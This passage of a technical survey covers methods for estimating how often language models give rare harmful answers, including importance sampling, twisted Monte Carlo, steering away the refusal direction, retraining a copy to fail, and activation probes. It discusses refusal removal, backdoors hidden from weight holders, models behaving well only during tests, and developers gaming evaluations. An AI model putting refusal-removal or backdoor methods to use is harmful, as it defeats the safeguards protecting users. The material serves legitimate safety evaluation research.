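| 0.1 (about 10%) | 1.6 | 20 | 22,000 |
| 0.2 (about 20%) | 7.4 | 160,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

In the example, a σ of 0.1 over 300 tokens would raise the number of answers needed from 200 to about 7,800, still far fewer than two million. A σ of 0.2 would raise it to 65 million, so plain sampling would be the better choice.

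Unstable weights usually make the estimate too low. With a σ of 0.2 and 300 tokens, half of the harmful answers have weights below 1/400 of the average. Most of the true total comes from a few answers with very large weights, and a small sample will probably contain none of them.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the mismatch in *PosteriorBench*. For each of 20 ordinary user prompts, they sampled 50 million answers of up to 50 tokens from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. They looked for behaviors that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing or writing a Chinese character, and compared the real examples with ones produced by various proposals, including the same model with a system prompt written by another language model.

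When asked what "get sandbagged" means, the target swore in about 1 in 18,000 answers. The researchers' best method of choosing a system prompt produced a proposal with an average ln(P/Q) of at least 25 over the real examples, with P and Q both restricted to answers that contain swearing. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula, importance sampling with this proposal would need roughly 80 billion answers, far more than plain sampling would. Trying more system prompts helped little beyond a certain point. The mismatch was larger in tests with answers of up to 2,048 tokens, partly because the differences add up over more tokens.

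One remedy is to use the altered prompt only for the opening of the answer and let the original model write the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under P and Q, so their ratios are 1 and only the opening affects the weight. With a σ of 0.2 and a switch after 20 tokens, the factor in the table falls from 160,000 to 2.2. The evaluator must be able to prefill the model's answer to make the switch. The method works best if the model's first words determine whether it complies, since the original model may otherwise go back to refusing.

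Xun and colleagues found that blending each proposal with the original model for some number of tokens, then switching to the original alone, reduced the mismatch for every method they tried. Drawing each answer under one of up to 16 system prompts also covered more of the real examples than using a single prompt. The evaluator then has to score each harmful answer under all the prompts, because any of them could have produced it.

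Angell and colleagues built their proposals by altering the target's internal activations, but they suggest that future work could find proposals that need only prefilling and token probabilities. The results from *PosteriorBench* suggest that a system prompt alone will often be too crude a proposal.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Ordinary importance sampling weights an answer only after the proposal has finished generating it. Sequential Monte Carlo generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the promising ones and drop the others. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned *twist function* ψ to decide which partial answers to copy. Ideally, ψ is the probability that a partial answer will end up harmful, which is also the ideal score for splitting.

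The program keeps K partial answers. After each new token, it gives each of them the weight

w_t = [P(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / Q(y_t | earlier tokens)] × ψ_t / ψ_(t−1)

where ψ₀ is 1 and the grader's verdict h(y) replaces ψ at the last token. It then draws K partial answers to continue, with chances proportional to their weights. The estimate of p(x) is the average weight at the first token times the average at the second, and so on to the end.

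Suppose the program starts 1,000 answers by sampling from the target. Of these, 990 open as refusals, and the twist function gives each a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending up harmful. The other ten open differently, and each gets a 1 in 100 chance. The average chance across all 1,000 is about 1.1 in 10,000. After resampling, about 910 of the 1,000 copies continue from the ten unusual openings. If the twist function is right, about nine of those copies become harmful answers, whereas 1,000 plain samples would contain about 0.1 harmful answers on average.

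A poor twist function doesn't bias the estimate, because later weights correct its mistakes, but it can greatly increase the variance. If the function gives a very low value to partial answers that often turn harmful, the program will usually drop them. Occasionally one will survive and make the estimate far too high.

The access the program needs depends on how it chooses new tokens. If it samples them from the target, the ratio P/Q is 1, so prefilling and a twist function are enough. Zhao and colleagues' more efficient version needs the target's probability for every possible next token at every step, because it multiplies each probability by the twist function and samples from the result.

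They tested both versions on a small story-writing model, TinyStories-33M, looking for stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain sampling from the model generally found none. Resampling with a learned twist function eventually gave accurate estimates, and the version that also used the twist function to choose tokens needed far fewer samples. In that version, copying and dropping partial answers made no visible difference.

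Learning a twist function requires harmful examples, which are scarce when failures are rare. In August 2026, Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu and colleagues proposed an extension called Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC. According to Xun and colleagues, it trains the twist function on examples with progressively higher classifier scores, much as the cross-entropy method aims at milder events first. This requires a score that rises gradually toward failure, so Xun and colleagues left the extension out of their comparison, which gave every method only yes-or-no labels. With those labels, learned twist functions did worse than fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behavior.

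Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) found in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that the original twisted method can be very noisy. Across 40 estimates of the probability of a toxic story, each using 14,336 samples, the average was 1.37 in 100,000, close to the reference value of 1.24. But the standard deviation was 4.3 in 100,000, compared with the 2.9 expected from plain sampling with the same number of samples. The twisted method did return zero only 12.5% of the time, while plain sampling would do so 84% of the time.

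The method did worse on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. For a request about illegal goods, which drew harmful answers 0.25% of the time, five runs of 1,024 samples each found none. Plain sampling would find two or three per run on average. The researchers compared it with their own method, so they may not have tuned it as well as its developers would have.

Liu and colleagues' method, *weighted ensemble*, sorts partial answers into groups and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Each continuation carries a share of its group's probability, so the estimate is again correct on average. A version that sorts only by the grader's score needs only prefilling, but it was less than half as efficient as plain sampling on the toxic story. The versions that were more efficient than plain sampling there, by a factor of about two at best, also used the model's internal activations.

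### Logit Path Extrapolation

Another method avoids importance weights by measuring a series of models between the target and a less safe variant. Developers often have such variants, which had less safety training or lost some of its effects later. *Logit Path Extrapolation*, which two researchers introduced in 2026, blends the two models' logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities:

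blended logits = α × target's logits + (1 − α) × variant's logits

The blend of the target and variant models gives each token a probability proportional to P_target^α × P_variant^(1−α), so it matches the variant at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. The evaluator can compute this from token probabilities instead of logits, but needs them for the whole vocabulary of both models, recomputed after each token.

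The procedure has four steps:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move toward the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers at each value, until at least half of them comply with the request.
2. From there, move back toward the target and draw up to 100 answers at each value. Stop when none comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate as a function of α.
4. Extend the line to α = 1.

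Suppose the blend complies 36% of the time at α = 0.5, 12% at 0.6 and 4% at 0.7. The rate falls by a factor of three for each 0.1, so the forecast for the target, at α = 1, is 4%/27, or about 0.15%. The forecast requires no more than 100 answers from each blend, but it is sensitive to chance. If two of the 100 answers at α = 0.7 comply instead of four, the forecast drops to 0.03%.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" variant, in which someone had removed the internal feature that drives refusals. They used 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and drew 100,000 reference answers to each from the target model. They kept the requests it never complied with in 100 answers, then split these into requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 answers and requests it never complied with. To measure how well each method told the two groups apart, they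 used the chance that it gives a random request from the first group a higher estimate than a random request from the second.

Logit Path Extrapolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. It also beat importance sampling with the abliterated variant as the proposal. This shows that the method sorts requests by risk well, but sorting doesn't require accurate rates, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score. A single false alarm by the grader would also put a safe request in the wrong group.

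A reader of the work objected that the variant may fail differently from the target. Suppose the target insults users in two ways, calling them a fool once in a million answers and a clown ten times in a million. The variant often says "fool" but almost never says "clown". Mixing in the variant makes "fool" common and leaves "clown" rare, so the fitted line describes only the first insult. Extending that line gives a rate of about one insult in a million answers, but the true rate is eleven in a million. The real curve must bend upward near α = 1, where the evaluator has no measurements.

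The reader suggested capping how much more likely any token can be under the blend than under the target. With a cap of 2, an answer of 100 tokens could become at most 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. One of the researchers replied that this is a good idea but is a way of choosing a proposal for importance sampling. This does not resolve the objection, though the researchers acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold in other settings. An evaluator could check for the problem by comparing the variant's failures with any known failures of the target, but a very safe target may have too few.

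### When the interface shows only part of the probabilities

Commercial services that return token probabilities have usually returned only some of them. What an evaluator can still do depends on what is missing.

If the service gives probabilities only for the model's own answers, the evaluator can't score a text of their choice. When they sample an answer under an altered prompt x′, they get its probability under x′, which is the denominator of its weight, but not its probability under x, which is the numerator. They therefore can't use importance sampling over answers unless the service offers another way to score the text.

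A list of the most likely next tokens is more useful, especially with prefilling. The evaluator can submit an answer one token at a time and look up each next token in the list, which takes 300 requests for a 300-token answer. If a token isn't listed, its probability is at most that of the lowest-ranked token that is. Using this maximum in the weights gives an estimate that is too high on average, and using zero gives one that is too low, so the evaluator can at least bracket the result.

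A short list of probabilities for the first token alone can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a compliant-sounding opening is listed with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The evaluator prefills that opening, and 40 of 100 continuations are harmful. Harmful answers with this opening then have a probability of about 4 in a million. Measuring that by plain sampling would take millions of answers. Openings that aren't on the list could add to the total probability of harm.

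Rounding does less damage if the service rounds the logarithms of the probabilities. Rounding to two decimal places changes each token's logarithm by at most 0.005. Over 300 tokens, these errors could multiply an answer's score by as much as 4.5, but if they are independent, they will typically change it by about 5%. Rounding the probabilities themselves is worse, because a token probability of 1 in 100,000 becomes zero at four decimal places.

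An evaluator can recover missing probabilities if the service also accepts a *logit bias*, a number that the user adds to one token's score. A bias of b changes a token's probability from p to

p′ = p × e^b / (1 − p + p × e^b)

For example, a bias of 10 raises a probability of 1 in 100,000 to 18%. The token then appears on the list, and the evaluator can solve the equation for p. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary recovers the full set of probabilities at one position. The evaluator can also estimate p′ without a list by counting how often the biased token appears in samples.

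This technique works only if the service accepts a bias and applies it before sampling or reporting probabilities. At the end of 2026, the version based on reported probabilities can't be used with most leading models, because their public interfaces return probabilities only with reasoning off or not at all. An outside evaluator who wants to score the model people use will generally need the developer's cooperation.

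## What model weights add

An evaluator who has the target's weights can alter the model as well as score its answers. This helps with importance sampling, where the best proposal produces harmful answers frequently but words them as the target would. A slightly altered copy of the target is a natural candidate. The weights also let the evaluator read the model's activations, which some methods use to estimate the probability of a failure that never appears in a sample.

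### Steering the target toward harm

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by *activation steering*, which changes the model's activations as it runs without changing its weights. They rely on earlier research showing that a chat model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations. To find this direction, they run the target on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and record the activations just before each answer begins. The difference between the average activations for the two sets, rescaled to length 1, is a candidate direction r.

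They compute candidates at many layers and token positions, then choose among them with 64 further requests. Removing the right direction should make the model comply with harmful requests while barely changing its answers to harmless ones. The steered model replaces each activation vector h with

h − β (r · h) r

where β sets the strength of the steering. At β = 1 the refusal component disappears, and smaller values only weaken it.

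Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but the target would rarely word them the same way, so the importance weights become uneven. The researchers use two adjustments to keep the proposal close to the target. One is to draw each token from a mixture of the two models:

Q(token) = (1 − λ) × P_steered(token) + λ × P_target(token)

The other, described earlier, is to let the target take over after a set number of tokens.

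Mixing at every token gives weaker protection than Hesterberg's defensive mixture, which caps the weight of a whole draw at 1/λ. Per-token mixing applies that cap to each token separately, and the caps multiply. With λ at 0.5, a 300-token answer could in principle have a weight of 2³⁰⁰. Sampling from the target alone after the first 20 tokens lowers the largest possible weight to about a million.

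The method chooses the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point together, using a version of the cross-entropy method:

1. Take a tenth of the requests and sample answers with randomly chosen settings.
2. Grade the answers and give each harmful one its importance weight.
3. Compute the probability of each harmful answer under every combination of settings on a grid.
4. Pick the combination with the highest weighted average of ln Q over the harmful answers.

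Step 3 needs no new samples, because the evaluator only has to score existing answers. The researchers then use the chosen settings to draw fresh answers to every request, and reweight those answers.

### How far the tests reach

On the 313 StrongREJECT requests, Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 steered answers with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 plain samples. The two agreed for most requests on all five models. The researchers report that steering required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 steered answers are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an evaluator who drew 500 plain samples would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

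The reference values are themselves very rough at this level. A request with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answers in 10,000 plain samples. The researchers left out requests that produced none, which also biases the comparison. The remaining requests at this level have an average reference value of about 1.6 in 10,000, so a perfect estimator would appear to give values that are too low.

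For Olmo-3-7B, the comparison covers only the 56 requests that ever drew a harmful answer. The experiment doesn't check the method's much smaller estimates, such as a 5 in a trillion chance that Phi-4 explains how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was exactly zero. An evaluator can't use the rule of three to turn such a zero into an upper limit on the target model's rate of harmful answers, because the rule would limit the steered model's rate instead.

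Steering also worked for behaviors other than complying with harmful requests. The researchers estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts when answering leading questions, with 20 questions for each behavior. They found the steering direction by comparing answers that showed the behavior with answers that did not, and added it to the activations. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer behavior.

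### Retraining the model to fail

An evaluator who steers a model needs examples to find the right direction and some harmful answers to choose the settings. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* presents a method that needs neither. The method trains a copy of the target to produce the rare event more often and uses the copy as the proposal.

Making failures common isn't enough, as the variance shows. Let r be the share of the proposal's answers that fail. Let D measure how uneven the weights of the failing answers are, as their variance divided by the square of their mean. With N answers, the squared relative standard error of the estimate is

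(1 − r + D) / (r × N)

If half of the proposal's answers fail and all of them have the same weight, 100 answers give a standard error of 10%. With D at 9 instead, the same precision takes 1,900 answers. Training can easily increase both r and D, because the quickest way to make a model fail often is to teach it one particular failure.

The method therefore trains for two goals at once. In each of 300 steps, the program draws 128 answers from the current copy and adjusts its weights to increase the average of

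S(y) − κ × R(y)

S is a score that rises as the event becomes more likely, and the program must be able to compute the gradient of S with respect to the weights. If the event is that a certain word appears, S is the word's average log probability across all positions in the answer. R measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the target's. The program raises κ when the importance weights in a batch become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary. After training, it freezes the copy and draws a fresh sample for the estimate.

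### Gains that depend on the event

The researchers tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. The answers were 10 to 50 tokens long. Most events were the appearance of a single word, which made it possible to know the true probabilities. At each position where the word hasn't yet appeared, the program records the probability that it comes next, then adds these up over the answer. The average of this sum is exactly the probability that the word appears, so ordinary answers are enough to measure a probability of one in a billion to within about 1%.

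The table shows how many answers each method needed for at least 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value on GPT-2 Small. The last column also counts the compute used to train the proposal, and a value below 1 means plain sampling used less compute. The first row is an average over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Answers, plain sampling | Answers, trained proposal | Saving in total compute |
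|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in 50 tokens | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,100 | 949-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "and" in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017-fold |

For single words with probabilities between 1 and 10 in 100 million, the average saving on GPT-2 Small was more than 800-fold at every answer length and accuracy level in the comparison. The saving was much smaller for combinations of words, which can occur in more ways. For the last event in the table, the procedure took about 60 times as much compute as plain sampling once training was included. Training takes the same amount of compute for a common event as for a rare one, so it reduces the total only when plain sampling would need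 a very large amount.

In another test, the event was a simple classifier rating the text as profane. The classifier adds up a score for each word. With 10-token answers from Gemma-2, the trained proposal needed 384 answers, not counting training, while plain sampling needed about 47,000. This is closer to a safety test, but the classifier is far simpler than a grader that judges whether instructions are dangerous.

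An evaluator needs a suitable score S to apply the method to harmful answers. The paper's example is an agent that gains permissions it shouldn't have and then deletes important data. A score for the whole sequence of actions may be hard to write, but every such failure includes a delete command, so S could reward that command. The proposal would also produce many harmless deletions, which the grader would discard, wasting some samples.

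A score that misses some kinds of failure is more dangerous. If S rewards only one type of delete command, training can make the others rarer than they are in the target, and the estimate will usually be too low. According to the paper, this problem may not show up in the observed weights.

### Multiplying samples inside the network

A model's activations can be used to estimate an event's probability even when no sample contains the event. Wu and Hilton (2024) started this line of work with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, written at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. They drew random prompts, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and always took the model's most likely next token. They then tried to estimate how often this would be a specific target token. All the randomness therefore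 comes from the prompts, as it does for a model with a hidden trigger.

*Quadratic logit decomposition* uses the activation vector that the model computes just before its final scores. The evaluator collects this vector for n prompts and splits each one into two parts, a and b. Part a lies along a direction that favors the target token, and part b is everything else. The evaluator chooses the split so that the parts are uncorrelated, then combines every a with every b to make n² artificial vectors. The estimated probability of the target token is the share of these vectors that would produce it.

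Suppose the model outputs the token only when both parts take extreme values, which each does on one prompt in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the true probability is 1 in 100 million. Among 65,536 prompts, each extreme value appears about seven times, but the two will almost certainly not appear together. Among the 4.3 billion artificial combinations, they appear together about 43 times, which gives the right estimate.

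However, uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. If the two extreme values never occur together in real prompts, the true probability is zero, but the estimate is still 1 in 100 million.

Wu and Hilton compared this method with two forms of importance sampling over prompts. Both use gradients to find tokens that raise the target token's score. One changes the probabilities at each position separately, and the other alters a prompt one token at a time. They tested the methods on models with one, two or four layers, using target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model and computed the reference values from 4.3 billion runs.

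Both forms of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. But many estimates were zero, and the researchers' measure of error is infinite for a zero. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a real evaluator couldn't do.

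### Estimating a failure without finding one

Despite this result, Wu and Hilton remained more interested in methods that use activations. Importance sampling has to find prompts that cause the failure, so it can't work when those prompts are too hard to find. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a chosen number, but anyone who understands the function can estimate that number's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

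The same reasoning could help with a model that behaves well only during tests. The evaluator would define a distribution of prompts broad enough that every possible deployment prompt has a nonzero chance of appearing. If a password of 20 random digits triggers harmful behavior, a prompt containing 20 random digits has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of triggering it. Sampling can't distinguish that probability from zero, but an estimate based on the model's internal workings might. Wu and Hilton say the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that an aligned model could never meet it by accident.

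A developer could also train a model to lower such an estimate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an estimate that doesn't depend on finding failures could make undiscovered failures less likely.

These hopes are still far from practice. Parulekar and Liu summarize a 2026 result in which Wu, Lecomte, Hilton and colleagues estimated the outputs of wide networks with random weights. They calculated how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running any samples. For some tasks, including rare events, this was more efficient than sampling. But the guarantees and experiments cover only simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. To work on trained language models, the Alignment Research Center's method would have to account for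 their learned structure.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu worked on the same problem as Wu and Hilton but used splitting instead of recombining parts. Splitting over prompts often stalls. Activations vary continuously, so Parulekar and Liu could use a continuous score, the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The event occurs when this difference reaches zero.

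Their program records activations for ordinary prompts and fits a distribution to them, using curves with heavier tails than the normal distribution. It then draws activations from the fitted distribution and applies splitting to them until the target token has the highest score. The gradient of the fitted distribution guides the small random changes made during splitting.

The result is the event's probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real distribution. The researchers traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The program can also reach activations that no actual prompt would produce.

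They also proposed a new way to score estimators. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability μ and an estimate μ̂ is

μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite loss. The new loss is

∫ (t − μ) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from μ to μ̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The penalties are about equal at α = 1.5, and higher values penalize underestimates more. When α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula reduces to the Itakura–Saito loss. Before averaging over events, the researchers multiply each loss by μ^(α − 2) so that the same relative error counts about equally at any probability.

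On Wu and Hilton's tasks, the best method depended on α. When α penalized overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did best because its errors were mostly overestimates, which that setting penalizes less. Without Wu and Hilton's curve-fitting step, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

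An evaluator who wants to avoid false reassurance might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition, which tends to overestimate, but its results aren't upper limits. The methods' errors varied from token to token by a factor of 4 to more than 1,000 (0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude). The models were also tiny, and the event was always a single token. For these reasons, evaluators can't yet accept such an estimate for a full harmful answer from a leading model without other evidence.

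### A guarantee from an internal probe

Srivastava gives a theorem for an evaluator with an internal *probe*, a program that reads a model's activations and reports whether a hidden condition, such as a trigger, is active. The probe has a sensitivity s and a false-positive rate f, like a grader, and its quality is

γ = s − f

A perfect probe has a γ of 1 and a useless one has a γ of 0. According to the theorem, the evaluator can estimate the average loss in deployment to within e, with probability at least 1 − η, from

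m = 18/(γ² e²) × ln(12/η)

deployment prompts and the same number of test prompts. For a probe with γ = 0.8, an error of one percentage point (e = 0.01) and η = 0.05, this gives

18/(0.64 × 0.0001) × ln(240) ≈ 1.5 million

The bound is too loose to be useful for rare failures. An error of one percentage point is 10,000 failures per million answers, so the result couldn't distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from zero. Reducing e to one in a million would take about 150 trillion prompts of each kind. Without a probe, 1.5 million clean answers to random deployment prompts would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 2 in a million.

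The proof also contains a mistake. To correct for the probe's errors, it combines the average loss on flagged prompts with the average loss on the others, but leaves out the size of each group. Suppose the condition is active on 10% of prompts in both samples, and the model fails on exactly those. Suppose also that the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the condition is active, so γ is 0.8. The true failure rate is 10%, but the method's estimate approaches 1.2% as the number of prompts grows.

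An evaluator who can grade the model's answers to deployment prompts doesn't need this correction. Averaging about 18,000 grades gives the same precision and confidence, by a standard inequality that the paper also uses. A probe is more useful when nobody can grade the answers, for instance because the harm would appear only later. It at least lets the evaluator estimate how often the condition is active. Estimating this to within one percentage point takes about 29,000 deployment prompts when γ is 0.8.

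Even that calculation requires knowing the probe's error rates. If the condition is active once in a million prompts, false alarms would far outnumber real detections, as they do with an imperfect grader.

### Backdoors hidden from someone with the weights

To measure a probe's sensitivity, the evaluator needs examples in which the hidden condition is active. The evaluator may have no such examples for a deliberately planted backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, described earlier, shows that in some simple networks a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data.

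Srivastava compares worst-case triggers of this kind with the defenses researchers use in practice. Some defenses look for prompts whose activations form a separate cluster, for a recognizable pattern in the weights, or for slight differences in the model's ordinary answers. Others test whether small changes to a prompt switch the behavior off. A trigger that depends on cryptography need not leave any of these traces, so a clean result rules out only backdoors that would have left them.

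Steering and retraining don't solve this problem, because both estimate p(x) for a prompt that the evaluator supplies. If the prompt lacks the trigger, its elicitation probability is low, and a correct estimate will be low too. The altered model may give many harmful answers, but so would an altered copy of a model without a backdoor. An estimate from activations could in principle account for a trigger that nobody has found, but it relies on assumptions, such as independence, that a dishonest developer could violate.

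Backdoors this well hidden matter most when the evaluator has reason to distrust the developer or someone else with access to the training process.

### Estimates without handing over the weights

An outside evaluator can use most of these methods without a copy of the weights, because the developer can run the calculation instead.

In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator writes the code and the developer runs it. For Angell and colleagues' method, the evaluator would supply the prompts, the grader and the steering program. The developer would return each sampled answer with its total log-probability under the target and under the proposal. The evaluator could then regrade the answers and recompute the estimate. These totals reveal much less about a model's architecture than the full list of probabilities at every token, so a company might agree to this more readily than to token-probability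 access.

The code can also include the model's hidden reasoning, which an outsider can't score through a public interface. Angell and colleagues give the formula for this case but tested only models that answer without reasoning. Reasoning can add thousands of tokens, so the proposal would probably have to switch back to the target early to keep the importance weights stable.

Alternatively, the developer can let the evaluator sample from a less safe variant and score the harmful answers under both models. Many companies already have a helpful-only version. But if training has changed the variant's wording as well as its willingness to help, small differences will compound over a long answer. With a typical mismatch of 20% per token, a 300-token answer would require about 160,000 times as many samples, as calculated earlier. A steered copy of the target that writes only the opening, then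 hands over to the unsteered target, should work better.

The evaluator doesn't have to trust the developer's account of how it made the variant, because the importance weights correct for the differences. But a poor variant will usually give an estimate that is too low, and a developer who wanted a reassuring result could supply a poor one on purpose. Asking for several variants made in different ways and comparing the results would make this deception harder.

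A secure session gives the evaluator the most freedom. The evaluator works on the developer's computers, where they can try different steering directions, train a proposal or build a probe, but they can't take the weights away. A secure session also takes the most time, which is a serious obstacle when outside evaluators may have a model for only a week.

### Checking a developer-run estimate

In all of these arrangements, the evaluator has to trust the developer about some facts. The most basic is that the developer ran the model it sells, with the same instructions, filters and sampling settings. Some processors can sign a record of which program and files they used. Such a record could show that the evaluator's code ran on a particular set of weights, but not that the public service uses those weights.

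The evaluator can partly check this by plain sampling through the public interface. Suppose they pick 50 requests for which the developer-run estimate is about 1 in 1,000, and send each one 2,000 times. They should see about 100 harmful answers, give or take 10, if the estimates are right, and about 200 if the true rates are twice as high. At the Claude Fable 5.2 price used earlier, the 100,000 answers would cost $1,200, plus the cost of any reasoning.

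Agreement at 1 in 1,000 supports the estimates for these requests, but doesn't verify an estimate of 1 in a billion for another request. The proposal might miss the main way that a rarer failure occurs, and a dishonest developer could falsify only the smallest estimates. The evaluator could test the software by running the same code on an open-weight model, where they could repeat every step, but this wouldn't test the developer's honesty.

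The evaluator should also fix the prompts, the grader, the settings and the number of runs in advance, and ask for every result. If the developer can repeat the procedure ten times and report the lowest estimate, that estimate will usually be too low even if each run was done correctly. Once the developer has seen the prompts, it can also train the model to refuse those requests. The evaluator can guard against this by withholding some prompts and later sending them to the public model.
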